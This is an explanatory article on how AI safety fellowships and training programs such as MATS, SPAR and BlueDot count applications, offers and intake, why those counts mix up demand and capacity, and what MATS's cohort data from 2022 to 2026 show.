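# Application and intake numbers of AI safety fellowships and training programs

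## What are AI safety training programs, and what do they count?

AI safety training programs are courses, research projects and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Some teach the basics to anyone with a few free hours a week. Others pay researchers to spend several months on a project under a mentor, who often works at an AI company or a research nonprofit. Topics range from technical work, such as checking whether a language model deceives its users, to government policy. Most of the programs began in 2021 or later. Nearly all have an application form, and many publish the number of applicants.

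Application and intake counts can indicate interest in AI safety, but they are hard to interpret. A program can only admit as many people as its money and mentors allow, and programs define "applied" and "accepted" differently.

The programs exist because their founders believe that too few people can do this work. The volunteers behind the first AI Safety Camp, in 2018, saw that few experts had time to train newcomers, and wanted to get beginners doing research without using up much of that time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set up its fellowship partly for engineers and researchers who like the idea of safety work but don't know how to move into it. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of the MATS fellowship, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview of January 2026, that hiring managers have money and open positions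 but find that candidates fall short. According to Kidd, people get hired because they have research experience, a finished piece of work and a reference from someone the employer trusts. MATS supplies those things, so Kidd has an interest in making this claim, but it fits how the programs work. Apart from the beginners' courses, nearly all of them are built around a mentor and a project.

### Courses, part-time projects and fellowships

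Introductory courses and reading groups take the least time and money. MIT AI Alignment, a student group, runs an eight-week reading group in which about ten people meet weekly with two student facilitators. BlueDot Impact teaches similar material online. Its early 2023 course on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) took about four hours a week for eight weeks, followed by a four-week project, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*. Its current introductory course, *AGI Strategy*, is free for participants and runs as many small discussion groups across time zones. Funders cover the cost, and BlueDot Impact has raised $71 million so far, according to its *About us* page. The 2022 alignment course cost £440 per student. Student groups can get funding from Kairos, an organization that supports people early in their AI safety careers.

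Part-time mentored projects come next in cost and commitment. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs beginners with mentors for three months of remote work. Kairos, which now runs it, expects most participants to put in 5 to 20 hours a week. AI Safety Camp has moved to a similar format. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists three months online at 10 hours a week. Participants in these programs usually work unpaid, and some organizers have had no budget. The students who ran SPAR's first round at Berkeley never applied for funding because they had heard that similar student programs had failed to get any. SPAR (2023) acknowledged that they could not promptly repay participants for computing costs. The first AI Safety Camp, a ten-day residential event, cost €11,572, or about €550 for each of the 21 people who came.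 That figure leaves out the organizers' unpaid work and some items they paid for themselves. Most of the organizers were too exhausted afterwards to lead another camp soon.

A full-time fellowship costs far more per person than a course. For the cohort (one run of a program) that starts in January 2027, MATS offers 12 weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend of $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, and a computing budget of up to $16,000 a month for technical projects. Fellows can then apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding, and most who apply get it. Ryan Kidd, raising money for the 2026 cohorts, put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 and described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. That figure is the cost of adding one person to an existing program, not the average cost per fellow. It may also be out of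 date, since a fellow who used the whole technical computing budget for 12 weeks would spend about $44,000 on computing alone. Even at $40,800, a fellowship place costs roughly seventy times as much as a place on the 2022 course.

AI companies fund their own fellowships. Anthropic designed its pilot as six months of research at 40 hours a week, with company funding and mentors, but did not employ the fellows. OpenAI (2026) offers a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027.

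Some programs fit none of these descriptions. ML4Good, for example, runs residential bootcamps that are full-time like a fellowship but aimed at people near the start of a career in the field. The bootcamps are free, and participants normally pay only for their travel.

The main programs began in this order:

- **April 2018:** A group of volunteers held the first AI Safety Camp in Gran Canaria. The idea came from Linda Linsefors, who was looking for other safety researchers to work alongside.
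- **May 2020:** Stanford faculty and students launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, or SERI, to study threats that could destroy civilization. EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* dates the launch to May 15. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described its first summer program, which offered undergraduates $7,500 stipends for projects on any such threat, AI among them.
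- **2021:** BlueDot's courses started as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Demand grew so sharply, according to Bernardi, in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, that the organizers founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a philanthropic grant.
- **Late 2021:** SERI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative started SERI MATS, then short for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for what was at first a two-month program. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists just over $1 million for the second cohort. MATS later became a separate nonprofit.
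- **Spring 2023:** The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students ran the first round of SPAR, borrowing the name and much of the design from a Stanford student group.
- **March 2025:** Anthropic scheduled the first cohort of its Fellows Program to begin.
- **April 2026:** OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship.

### From a first click to a place

Some programs collect expressions of interest before applications open. Submitting one takes a minute and doesn't commit anyone to anything. For summer 2026, MATS let people leave their names and hear from it when applications opened. SPAR (2025) collected expressions of interest in the same way before its fall round.

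A *completed application* is a form that someone has submitted in full. Some people start a form and abandon it, so a count of started forms is higher than a count of completed ones. The long series of MATS figures in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* includes only completed applications. For the summer 2026 cohort, MATS (2026) took general applications from December 16 to January 18 and said that most people finished in one to two hours. MATS had shortened the form that year, and a shorter form probably brings in more applications even if interest stays flat.

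An *applicant* is one person, however many applications that person submits. The number of applications barely exceeds the number of applicants in MATS's summer 2026 records, which hold 2,210 completed applications from 2,203 people. The gap grows where candidates apply separately to several mentors or projects. It could be very large across programs, because someone who applies to four fellowships in a year is counted in four totals. *Interview offers*, from CaRMS, the service that matches Canadian medical graduates to residencies, also notes that one applicant may submit several applications.

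MATS (2026) described how it selected fellows after its application deadline. A language model screened out applicants who clearly missed a minimum standard. Further automated grading scored the rest, and for the largest track it covered research skills, technical ability and "soft skills". Most of those who advanced did so on their scores. Everyone who advanced then chose streams, which are mentors or groups of mentors who pick their own fellows. The streams reviewed their candidates, often with a work test or an interview, and ranked the ones they wanted. At SPAR, mentors review applications on a rolling basis before the deadline, and the program advises people to apply early.

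*Intake* is the number of people who take up a place in a cohort. It differs from the number of *offers* because some people decline, or accept and then can't come. MATS made its offers between mid-March and early April for a June start. AI Safety Camp accepted 25 people for its first camp, and 4 of them were unable to attend. Long waits for a decision presumably make this worse. OpenAI closed applications for its fellowship on May 3 and promised answers by July 25, nearly twelve weeks later, by which time a strong candidate may have taken a job.

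Intake is also different from *capacity*, the number of people a program has the money, mentors, staff and space to take in a cohort. A program that could take 100 people but finds only 85 it wants has a capacity of 100 and an intake of 85.

### How one cohort can have two acceptance rates

An *acceptance rate* is offers or intake divided by applications. A program can choose whether to use offers or intake, and what counts as an application. The following example uses an invented fellowship.

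About 2,800 people open the program's general form, and 1,750 submit it. The staff invite everyone who submits the form to apply to individual mentors. Of these, 1,000 people send a total of 2,500 mentor applications, because most apply to two or three mentors. The mentors make 70 offers, and 60 people turn up on the first day.

| What goes on the bottom of the fraction | Count | Rate by offers (70) | Rate by intake (60) |
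|---|---|---|---|
| General forms started | 2,800 | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| General forms completed | 1,750 | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| People who applied to at least one mentor | 1,000 | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| Applications to individual mentors | 2,500 | 2.8% | 2.4% |

The director can truthfully tell a funder that the program accepts 4% of applicants and a student that it accepts 7%, because the second figure leaves out 750 applicants. In this example, those applicants dropped out, so 7% is more useful to someone who means to finish the process. If staff had instead rejected them after the general form, 4% would be fairer, because 7% would omit those rejections.

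A program's acceptance rate depends on which applicants it counts. In the January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd gave two rates for the latest MATS cohort: 4 to 5% of the people who filled in the initial form, and 6.5 to 7% of those who went on to apply to mentors. Kidd suggested focusing on the higher one. If a website listed only "7%", readers couldn't tell which group it was based on, and comparing it with another program's 4% would be close to meaningless.

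### What programs publish and what they keep to themselves

Programs mostly publish numbers that suit an announcement, such as total applications, participants and sometimes an acceptance rate, and these are often running totals. The Better Futures Fellowship, a nine-week online program, advertises 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants over 11 runs of various AI safety courses. These totals don't show whether applications rose or fell between runs, or how selective any one run was. BlueDot Impact says it has trained more than 10,000 people, but doesn't give the number of applicants alongside that total.

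A program can report its admissions more fully with a small table. BMS, a graduate school of mathematics in Berlin, lists applications, offers, acceptances and refusals for every year. In 2024 it had 283 applications and made 35 offers, of which 23 people accepted and 12 declined. Anyone can calculate from these figures that its acceptance rate was 12% by offers and 8% by intake.

AI safety programs almost never include waiting lists in their figures, but MATS does. For summer 2026, MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 126 offers and 63 more people on the waiting list. A companion analysis, *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, treats both groups as having met the mentors' standard. The total, 189, is the closest thing to a public count of *qualified applicants*, meaning people a program would take if it had room. The true number is probably higher,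 because a mentor with two places has little reason to rank a tenth candidate, however good.

Other programs must have similar information. ML4Good, for example, has seven versions of its rejection letter and puts applicants who came close to acceptance on a waiting list, which would be difficult without a record of who they were. But programs rarely say how many qualified people they turned away.

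Unfilled places are even harder to see from outside. A mentor may find nobody suitable, or a fellow may withdraw a week before the start, too late for the program to bring in someone from the waiting list. Either way, the cohort is slightly smaller than planned, and the published intake doesn't show that a place went unfilled.

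## How can demand be separated from capacity in these numbers?

A fellowship's intake can't exceed its capacity, and it can't exceed the number of qualified applicants who would say yes to an offer. If the staff fill every place they can, intake is the smaller of those two numbers:

intake = min(capacity, qualified applicants who would accept an offer)

Suppose a fellowship has 50 places and a donor is thinking of paying for 50 more. The table gives the intake for four possible numbers of qualified applicants who would accept a place. All the numbers are invented.

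| Qualified applicants who would accept | Intake with 50 places | Intake with 100 places | Fellows gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| 200 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

With 50 places, the fellowship takes 50 people whether 50, 80 or 200 would have come. In the last two rows capacity *binds*, meaning that a shortage of places keeps intake down. Full places show that at least 50 qualified people wanted one, but not how many more did. Economists call demand *censored* when the records cut it off like this. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (Chen, Jin and Qin, 2026) describes the same problem in shops. If a shop sells four units and has stock left over, demand was four, but if it sells out at four, demand was four or more.

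In the row with 30 applicants, the program already takes everyone it wants, so the donor would add no fellows by funding more places alone. Money might still help if the program spent it on recruitment, training or a better stipend, since those can raise the number of people who qualify and accept.

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a program filled its places, because programs seldom publish their capacity. An intake of 50 could mean 50 full places and hundreds of good applicants turned away, or 70 places with 20 of them empty. The only safe inference is that the capacity and the number of qualified, willing applicants were each at least 50. *Methods of Estimation for Markets in Disequilibrium* (Fair and Jaffee, 1972) makes the general point that when supply and demand don't balance, the quantity traded can't generally be used as a measure of either one. Fellowships are an extreme case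 because they ration places by rejecting people and have no price that could rise until the surplus applicants gave up.

A long history of intake numbers doesn't separate demand from capacity either. In *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) studied a shop that had never stocked more than a certain amount, and found that more sales records of the same kind could not show how much demand lay above that level. Similarly, ten cohorts of 50 fellows are consistent with either 60 or 600 qualified applicants a year.

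The formula is a simplification because the two numbers inside the brackets can each shift a little in response to the other. Mentors with a very strong pool probably raise their standards, and some would take an extra fellow for an outstanding candidate.

### What the acceptance rate adds

When a program calculates its acceptance rate by intake rather than by offers,

intake = applications × acceptance rate

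This is true by definition, so the acceptance rate adds no information for anyone who already has the other two numbers. The same identity in growth rates is

(1 + growth in intake) = (1 + growth in applications) × (1 + growth in acceptance rate)

Adding the percentage changes in applications and acceptance rate gives a close estimate of the change in intake, but only when the changes are small. If applications grow by 5% and the acceptance rate falls by 2%, intake grows by about 3%. If applications double while places rise by 20% and are all filled, the acceptance rate falls by 40%, because 1.2 = 2 × 0.6. Adding +100% and −40% would then give intake growth of 60%, three times the true figure.

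The European Research Council's Starting Grants, which fund early-career scientists, are a real example. The council received 4,807 applications in the 2026 round, according to ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). A year later it received 7,710, while the number of grants it planned to award dropped from 421 to 373. Applications grew by 60%, planned grants fell by 11%, and the success rate fell by about 45%, from 8.8% to 4.8%. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) lists two causes for the rise in applications. The council had raised the eligibility limit from seven to ten years after the doctorate, and language models had made proposals much faster to write. Neither cause implies that more scientists had become interested in research.

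### The same totals with and without more demand

Suppose a fellowship gets 1,000 completed applications in its first year, each from a different person, and takes 50 fellows. In its second year it gets 2,000 and takes 60. Suppose also that every qualified applicant would accept an offer. The second year could look like either of the two right-hand columns.

| | First year | Second year, if qualified applicants doubled | Second year, if only unqualified applicants increased |
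|---|---|---|---|
| Completed applications | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Intake | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Acceptance rate (by intake) | 5% | 3% | 3% |
| Qualified applicants | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Unqualified applicants | 900 | 1,800 | 1,900 |
| Unmet demand | 50 | 140 | 40 |

Most programs would publish only the first three rows, which are identical in the two second-year columns. The last row shows *unmet demand*, the number of qualified applicants turned away only for lack of a place. If the number of qualified applicants doubled, unmet demand nearly tripled. In that case, a donor who paid for 100 more places would get 100 more fellows. If only the number of unqualified applicants increased, unmet demand fell, because the ten new places went to qualified applicants who would otherwise have been rejected, and only 40 of the donor's 100 places would be filled.

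The difference matters to applicants too. A qualified applicant had a 50% chance of a place in the first year. That chance falls to 30% if the number of qualified applicants doubled, but rises to 60% if it stayed at 100. In the second case, admission gets easier for qualified applicants even though the published acceptance rate falls from 5% to 3%.

Researchers on American college admissions have faced the same problem, with far better data. *Playing the Admissions Game* (Bound, Hershbein and Long, 2009) warns that a college's acceptance rate is only a partial guide to competition, because the mix of applicants and the number of applications per student both change. Students from the top two fifths of the ability range made up 69.4% of applicants to four-year colleges in 1972 and 57.7% in 2004. The economists therefore used surveys that followed individual students to estimate how the 1972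 applicants would have fared in later years. They found that these applicants' chance of getting into a four-year college would have been about 9% lower in 2004 than in 1972, and their chance at selective private colleges 22.5% lower, so competition had grown even after allowing for the weaker mix. An AI safety program could try something similar by running old applications through its current selection process.

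A single program can also draw more applicants without any growth in the total number of applicants. *The Changing Selectivity of American Colleges* reports that the top tenth of colleges became much more selective over five decades while at least half became less selective. It attributes this to students caring less about how close a college was to home and more about its resources, rather than to a general shortage of places. A well-known fellowship's acceptance rate could fall for a similar reason if applicants shift toward it from lesser-known programs.

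### Evidence that could settle it

Waiting lists are the most direct evidence. In the invented fellowship, a complete list would grow from 50 people to 140 if the qualified applicants had doubled, and shrink to 40 if they had not. But a program that expects five withdrawals may list only ten people, however many good candidates it has. Long lists can also overstate demand. Joining is usually free, so a list can include people who barely want the place or who are waiting on several programs at once. A nonprofit may also like having a long list because it looks like a sign of quality.

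The lowest admitted score can help show whether the number of qualified applicants has grown. In the first year, the fellowship admitted the best 50 of 100 qualified people. If it now admits the best 60 of 200, the lowest admitted score should rise. If there are still only 100, the score should drop slightly, because the fellowship is admitting more people from a pool of the same size. The comparison only works if a given score means the same thing in both years, which won't be true if staff change the questions or grade applicants relative to each other.

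AI-written applications are a newer difficulty. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, which the European Union awards to researchers with doctorates, had about 17,000 applicants in 2025 and funded 1,610. Science|Business' *“Coin toss” competition for prestigious EU grants leaves many excellent projects unfunded* reports that some proposals scoring 97 out of 100 were not funded. Only 5% fell below the quality threshold, compared with 20% in 2018, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Taken at face value, these figures mean that more than 14,000 qualified applicants went without a fellowship. Researchers may have improved, but Bulla and Mikula, in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, point out that scores bunched together at the same time as language models were rapidly adopted. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon,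 who analyzed applications to 12 funders, say nobody can yet determine how much of the change comes from AI.

The evidence that AI has made written applications less informative is firmer. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied the job site Freelancer.com. Employers there were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but that premium disappeared after language models arrived. A high score on a written form is therefore weaker evidence of ability than it was in 2021. A supervised work test or an interview would be a better basis for comparing cohorts, if the program kept it the same from year to year.

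Unfilled places suggest that capacity did not limit intake, unless they come from late withdrawals. But programs that match fellows to particular mentors can have empty places and unmet demand at the same time. Suppose two mentors have ten places each. One has 30 qualified applicants, the other has 6, and nobody suits both. The program admits 16 people, leaves 4 places empty and turns away 20 qualified applicants. The min() formula works for each mentor separately, but not for the program as a whole, where 20 places and 36 qualified applicants would give an intake of 20.

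A sudden change in funding comes closest to an experiment. If a grant raises capacity from 50 to 100 and the program fills all 100 places without lowering its standard, capacity must have been limiting intake. If intake stops at 70, that is how many qualified people would come. Kumar and Mouchtaki's work on shops suggests that one such trial is very useful. In their simulated case with 50 past records, replacing a single censored record with one from a day when the shop had stocked enough to see all of the demand cut the worst-case avoidable cost of a standard stocking method by about 23.5%. Replacing five cut it by about 61%. Their model assumes that the pattern of demand stays the same over time, which is hard to believe of interest in AI safety. Even so, a program can probably learn more about demand from one unusually large cohort than from several more of the usual size.

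Funding rarely changes at random, though. Chen and colleagues note that a manager may stock more on days when a private forecast predicts heavy demand, which makes those days unrepresentative. Donors may likewise pay for more places because they already expect a strong pool, and the money may arrive in the same months as alarming AI news. A program under pressure to fill its new places may relax its standards without saying so. Cuts are just as hard to interpret, because demand and capacity can change in the same year. The number of researchers winning R01 grants, the main American grants for individual biomedical researchers, fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* attributes the lower success rate for early-career researchers partly to more applicants. It also cites a new rule that made the National Institutes of Health (NIH)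 pay for multiyear grants up front, which left less money for new ones.

The later careers of rejected applicants can show whether the program was right to think them unqualified. If many soon do good safety research elsewhere, the program probably turned away qualified people. But they may have succeeded because of a year of extra study, in which case the rejection was correct at the time. Those who leave the field may never have been very interested, or the rejection may have put them off. Successful people are also easier to find, so a casual search will make the rejected group look stronger than it is. Comparing applicants who narrowly missed a place with those who narrowly got one avoids some of these problems.

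### How extra places create applications

The number of applicants depends on the number of places, although the discussion so far has assumed it doesn't. Applying makes sense when the chance of success, multiplied by what a place is worth, exceeds the cost of applying. Suppose a place is worth $20,000 to someone and the application takes a day that they value at $300. If they think they have a 1% chance, the application is worth $200 to them and they don't apply. If the fellowship doubles its places and their chance rises to 2%, the application is worth $400 and they apply, even though they are no more interested in AI safety than before.

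Growth brings in applicants in other ways too. Each new mentor has students and readers who may never have considered the program, and a new policy track attracts people who would not have applied to do technical research. A larger program can also afford more advertising and has more former fellows to recommend it. If a fellowship grows from 50 places to 100 while its applications grow from 1,000 to 2,000, its acceptance rate stays at 5%. Those totals are consistent with the program expanding to keep up with demand, but also with the expansion producing the applications.

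Lowering the cost of applying has the same effect as raising the chance of success. In the example, an AI tool that cut the cost from $300 to $50 would make even the 1% chance worth taking. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose 'existential threat' to how grants are awarded*, Rees expects the cost of one more application to fall to zero as AI agents write and submit proposals. Freelancer.com limits how many applications each worker can send. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of the site, suggests that AI could increase applications much more where no such limit exists.

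The best-documented case of money attracting applicants is the doubling of the NIH budget, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Applications for R01 grants rose from about 24,240 to 29,573 over those years, according to The Finch and Pea's *The state of R01 funding and how we got here* (2012). In *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen interpret the growth in proposals as an ordinary response to incentives, with more and larger awards attracting more applicants. That is plausible, but the NIH also thought it should fund roughly a quarter of proposals, so it may have made more awards partly because it received more proposals.

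Between 2003 and 2006, new submissions to the NIH rose even though it cut the number of new awards by 20%. Scientists who feared losing their labs revised their rejected proposals and resubmitted them, and by 2007 researchers were submitting about two proposals for every award they won. Freeman and Van Reenen expected this to fade as discouraged people left the field, but in the short run applications had risen both when funding grew and when it shrank. Applications to fellowships could rise in the same way, since everyone they turn away for lack of room can apply again next year, and to several other programs in the meantime.

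Application numbers are most useful as a measure of interest when a program's places, mentors, advertising and application form have all stayed roughly the same. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships partly met this condition in 2026, because their funding barely changed. They drew a record 21,627 applicants, about 27% more than the year before, while their budget fell from €404 million to €399 million, according to The Brussels Times' *Record-breaking demand for EU research fellowships as competition soars* (2026). Extra funding can't explain that increase, but proposals may have become easier to write.

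## What do the MATS numbers show?

MATS has published more admissions data than most AI safety fellowships, with application counts going back to 2023. In summer 2023, it had 461 applicants and took 60 fellows. For summer 2026, it had about 2,200 applicants, of whom 108 accepted a place. Applications nearly quintupled, while intake less than doubled. Much of the growth in applications came between 2023 and 2024, and some of the rise between 2025 and 2026 may come from a change in what MATS counted.

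| Cohort | Applications | Intake | Mentors | Acceptance rate (by intake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 (1.0) | None (by nomination) | About 5 | – | – |
| Summer 2022 (2.0) | About 90 (inferred) | About 30 | 5 | 33% (Kidd's figure) |
| Winter 2022–23 (3.0) | – | – | – | – |
| Summer 2023 (4.0) | 461 | 60 | 15 | 13% |
| Winter 2023–24 (5.0) | 429 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 15% |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | – | – | – |
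| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | – | – | – |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | 98 | – | 6.7% |
| Winter 2025–26 (9.0) | 1,296 | – | – | – |
| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | 108 | 100 (planned) | 4.9% |

A dash marks a gap in the series. The 2023 counts come from reviews that MATS wrote after each cohort. The counts from summer 2024 onward come from a May 2026 selection analysis, which includes MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* The analysis is on a website with no MATS branding and no named author, so it needs checking.

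The counts in the analysis are consistent with what MATS has said elsewhere. In a MATS fundraising update, Kidd reported 1,220 applicants for summer 2024, about 3% more than the 1,184 in the analysis. MATS's *Summer 2026*, a page on its site, gives the same planned size for that cohort as the analysis does, 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The 1,454 applications for summer 2025 give an acceptance rate very close to one Kidd has quoted. Duplicates barely affect the counts, since MATS found between 3 and 24 in each cohort, less than 2% of the total. The written commentary is less reliable than the counts and in places contradicts the tables beside it.

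### From five people to more than a hundred

Kidd, who took part in the pilot, told The Cognitive Revolution that it had about five participants. There were no open applications, and the organizers chose people nominated from an introductory AI safety course, so the pilot's size doesn't indicate demand.

MATS began taking open applications in summer 2022 and, according to Kidd, accepted 33% of applicants that round. MATS says its twice-yearly program grew from 30 scholars (its old word for fellows) and 5 mentors. If the 30 scholars were the summer 2022 cohort, about 90 people applied.

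A year later, MATS had 461 applicants. It accepted 69 of them into a month of remote training and reported an acceptance rate of 15%. Only 60 went on to the research phase, because some mentors used the training as another round of selection. The next winter MATS had 429 applicants and again reported 15%, but this time counted the 63 people who reached the research phase. Counted the same way, the summer rate was 13%, so admission got slightly easier even though the published rate stayed the same.

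Acceptance rates varied widely between mentors in both cohorts. Individual mentors accepted between 0% and 31% of their applicants in summer 2023, and between 2.6% and 33% that winter. The mentor who accepted nobody had received no application that met their standard. A shortage of money also limited the number of fellows MATS could take in both cohorts.

Applications then jumped to 1,184 for summer 2024, 2.6 times the previous summer's 461 and the largest rise between any two cohorts of the same season in the series. From that point the counts come from the selection analysis instead of the reviews, but Kidd's figure of 1,220, which dates from the time, shows a jump of the same size. A change in the application process could still explain part of the rise. In 2023, most mentors set demanding questions of their own. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, asked applicants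 to spend about ten hours on a small research problem. MATS accepted that this difficulty would put some promising people off. If the 461 had all finished tasks like these, they were a more determined group than people who had only completed a general form.

Intake can't have grown nearly as fast as applications. In The Cognitive Revolution interview of January 2026, Kidd said MATS had had 446 fellows so far. The cohorts with known or approximate intakes account for 256 of them, which leaves about 190 for winter 2022–23, summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 combined, or about 63 per cohort on average. If the summer 2024 intake had risen 2.6 times along with applications, it would have been about 154, leaving only 36 people for the other two cohorts. This assumes that the 446 excludes the winter cohort that was just starting, which seems right because MATS was already advertising "450+" researchers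 while applications for that cohort were still open. At least one person has taken part twice, so the number of places may have been slightly higher than the number of people.

The number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows. MATS had 15 mentors for 60 fellows in summer 2023, or four fellows per mentor. Its plan for summer 2026 was 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 per mentor. Many of these mentors work together. The largest stream that summer was a coalition of researchers from Anthropic and other organizations who shared one application form and supervised projects jointly. The number of mentors is therefore a poor guide to how many fellows MATS could take. MATS also had plenty of mentor applicants. It had 78 for winter 2024–25, and it accepted only 27% of those who applied for winter 2025–26. Kidd thinks mentor applications are growing by a factor of about 1.5 each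 year.

### Why summer 2025 has two acceptance rates

Kidd put the acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. MATS confirmed that summer's intake of 98 when it reported that 75 of its 98 researchers were continuing into the extension program. Dividing 98 by the 1,454 completed applications gives 6.7%, which matches Kidd's 7%. If 98 people were 4.3% of first-stage applicants, there were about 2,280 such applicants, so roughly 830 people filled in the first form but didn't finish the later steps, which included applying to particular mentors.

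This reconciles the two rates, but it makes the comparison with summer 2026 doubtful. For that round, MATS scored everyone's first form before letting anyone apply to a stream, and most people never reached the stream applications. The 2,210 "completed applications" for summer 2026 must therefore be completed first forms, while the 1,454 for summer 2025 appear to be people who had finished every part of the application.

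| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Completed applications" in the MATS series | 1,454 | 2,210 | +52% |
| First-stage applicants | About 2,280 | 2,203 | −3% |
| Intake | 98 | 108 | +10% |
| Intake as a share of completed applications | 6.7% | 4.9% | Down |
| Intake as a share of first-stage applicants | 4.3% | 4.9% | Up |

On the usual count, applications grew by half and admission became harder. On the first-stage count, applications were flat and admission became slightly easier.

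The truth is probably in between. The 2,280 may include people who started the first form in 2025 but didn't finish it, while the 2026 figure excludes such people. There is also some reason to expect growth, because MATS had shortened its form for 2026, and Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that it had only just begun to advertise, by sponsoring podcasts and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. But if the first-stage figures are comparable, they suggest that interest among potential applicants had stopped growing, or even fallen. MATS could settle this by publishing the number of completed first forms for 2025.

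### Growth from one year to the next

Each winter cohort has drawn fewer applications than the summer before it, by 7% in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 11% in 2025. This may be because students can more easily attend in summer, although they made up almost half of the fellows in winter 2023–24 and only about a third the summer before. The seasonal difference makes consecutive cohorts a bad basis for measuring growth. Applications rose 71% from winter 2025–26 to summer 2026, but 52% from summer 2025 to summer 2026.

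| Cohorts compared | Applications | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2024 | 461 to 1,184 | 2.57 times |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | 1,184 to 1,454 | 1.23 times |
| Summer 2025 to summer 2026 | 1,454 to 2,210 | 1.52 times (definition may have changed) |
| Winter 2023–24 to winter 2024–25 | 429 to 878 | 2.05 times |
| Winter 2024–25 to winter 2025–26 | 878 to 1,296 | 1.48 times |

Kidd estimated in January 2026 that applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year, "depending upon how you slice it." The estimate can't have included the final count for summer 2026, because applications were still open. Summer applications grew by an average factor of 1.78 a year from 2023 to 2025, and winter applications by 1.74 a year over two years, both slightly above Kidd's range. Growth looks slower without the 2024 jump. The summer 2025 and winter 2025–26 cohorts together had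 1.33 times as many applications as the two cohorts a year earlier.

Kidd also guessed that growth would continue at about 1.5 times a year. The summer 2026 count was 1.52 times the previous summer's, which would make the guess very accurate if both summers used the same definition. The winter growth figure of 1.48 is probably the best recent estimate, because both cohorts came before the 2026 overhaul of the application process. But this is only one comparison, and MATS had already moved part of its review to a central team for winter 2025–26.

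Future comparisons will be harder because MATS now runs three cohorts a year. It set a June 7 deadline for its first autumn cohort, less than five months after the summer deadline, and says applications for winter 2027 closed on September 6. Someone rejected for the summer can now apply twice more in the same year. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that about 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied to an earlier cohort. The new schedule could raise that share and spread the same people across more cohorts. Annual totals might then rise, or applications per cohort fall, without any change in interest.

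MATS has also changed what it offers applicants. It introduced tracks in biosecurity and in founding organizations in autumn 2026, and its monthly stipend rises from $5,000 that autumn to $6,400 in winter 2027. MATS expected the autumn cohort to attract at least as many applications as the summer one. The next summer count will come after MATS opens applications for 2027 on December 17.

### Who the additional applicants were

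The selection analysis also gives the percentage of each cohort at each education level. Multiplying these percentages by the number of applications gives a rough count of people at each level.

| Education level | Summer 2024 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Bachelor's | 520 | 520 | 770 |
| Master's | 380 | 480 | 710 |
| Doctoral | 240 | 390 | 180 |
| Missing from the breakdown | 20 | 30 | 550 |

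The number of applicants at bachelor's level didn't change between summer 2024 and summer 2025. Nearly all the growth came from people with master's degrees or at doctoral level. This is some evidence that MATS wasn't simply attracting more beginners. But a doctorate in an unrelated subject may not help much, and people who know the program disagree about whether recent fellows are better than earlier ones.

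The apparent drop in doctoral applicants in 2026 is probably an artifact of missing data. Their share fell from 28% in winter 2025–26 to 8% in summer 2026, but the four education shares for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, compared with 98% to 101% in earlier cohorts. MATS left applicants with no recorded education level out of the breakdown, and about 550 people are missing from it. If all of them were at doctoral level, the doctoral share would be 33%, higher than in any earlier cohort. A change in the form could easily have caused the gap, for example if current doctoral students no longer fitted one of the four categories.

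In its commentary, MATS says the bachelor's share grew across cohorts, but its own table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. It also describes a modest decline in doctoral applicants, although their share rose in every cohort until the doubtful one.

### How 2,203 applicants became 108 fellows

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives applicant numbers for every stage of the summer 2026 process. The last row of the table below comes from MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*.

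| Step | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached Stage 3, where applicants choose streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got as far as a work test, interview or ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
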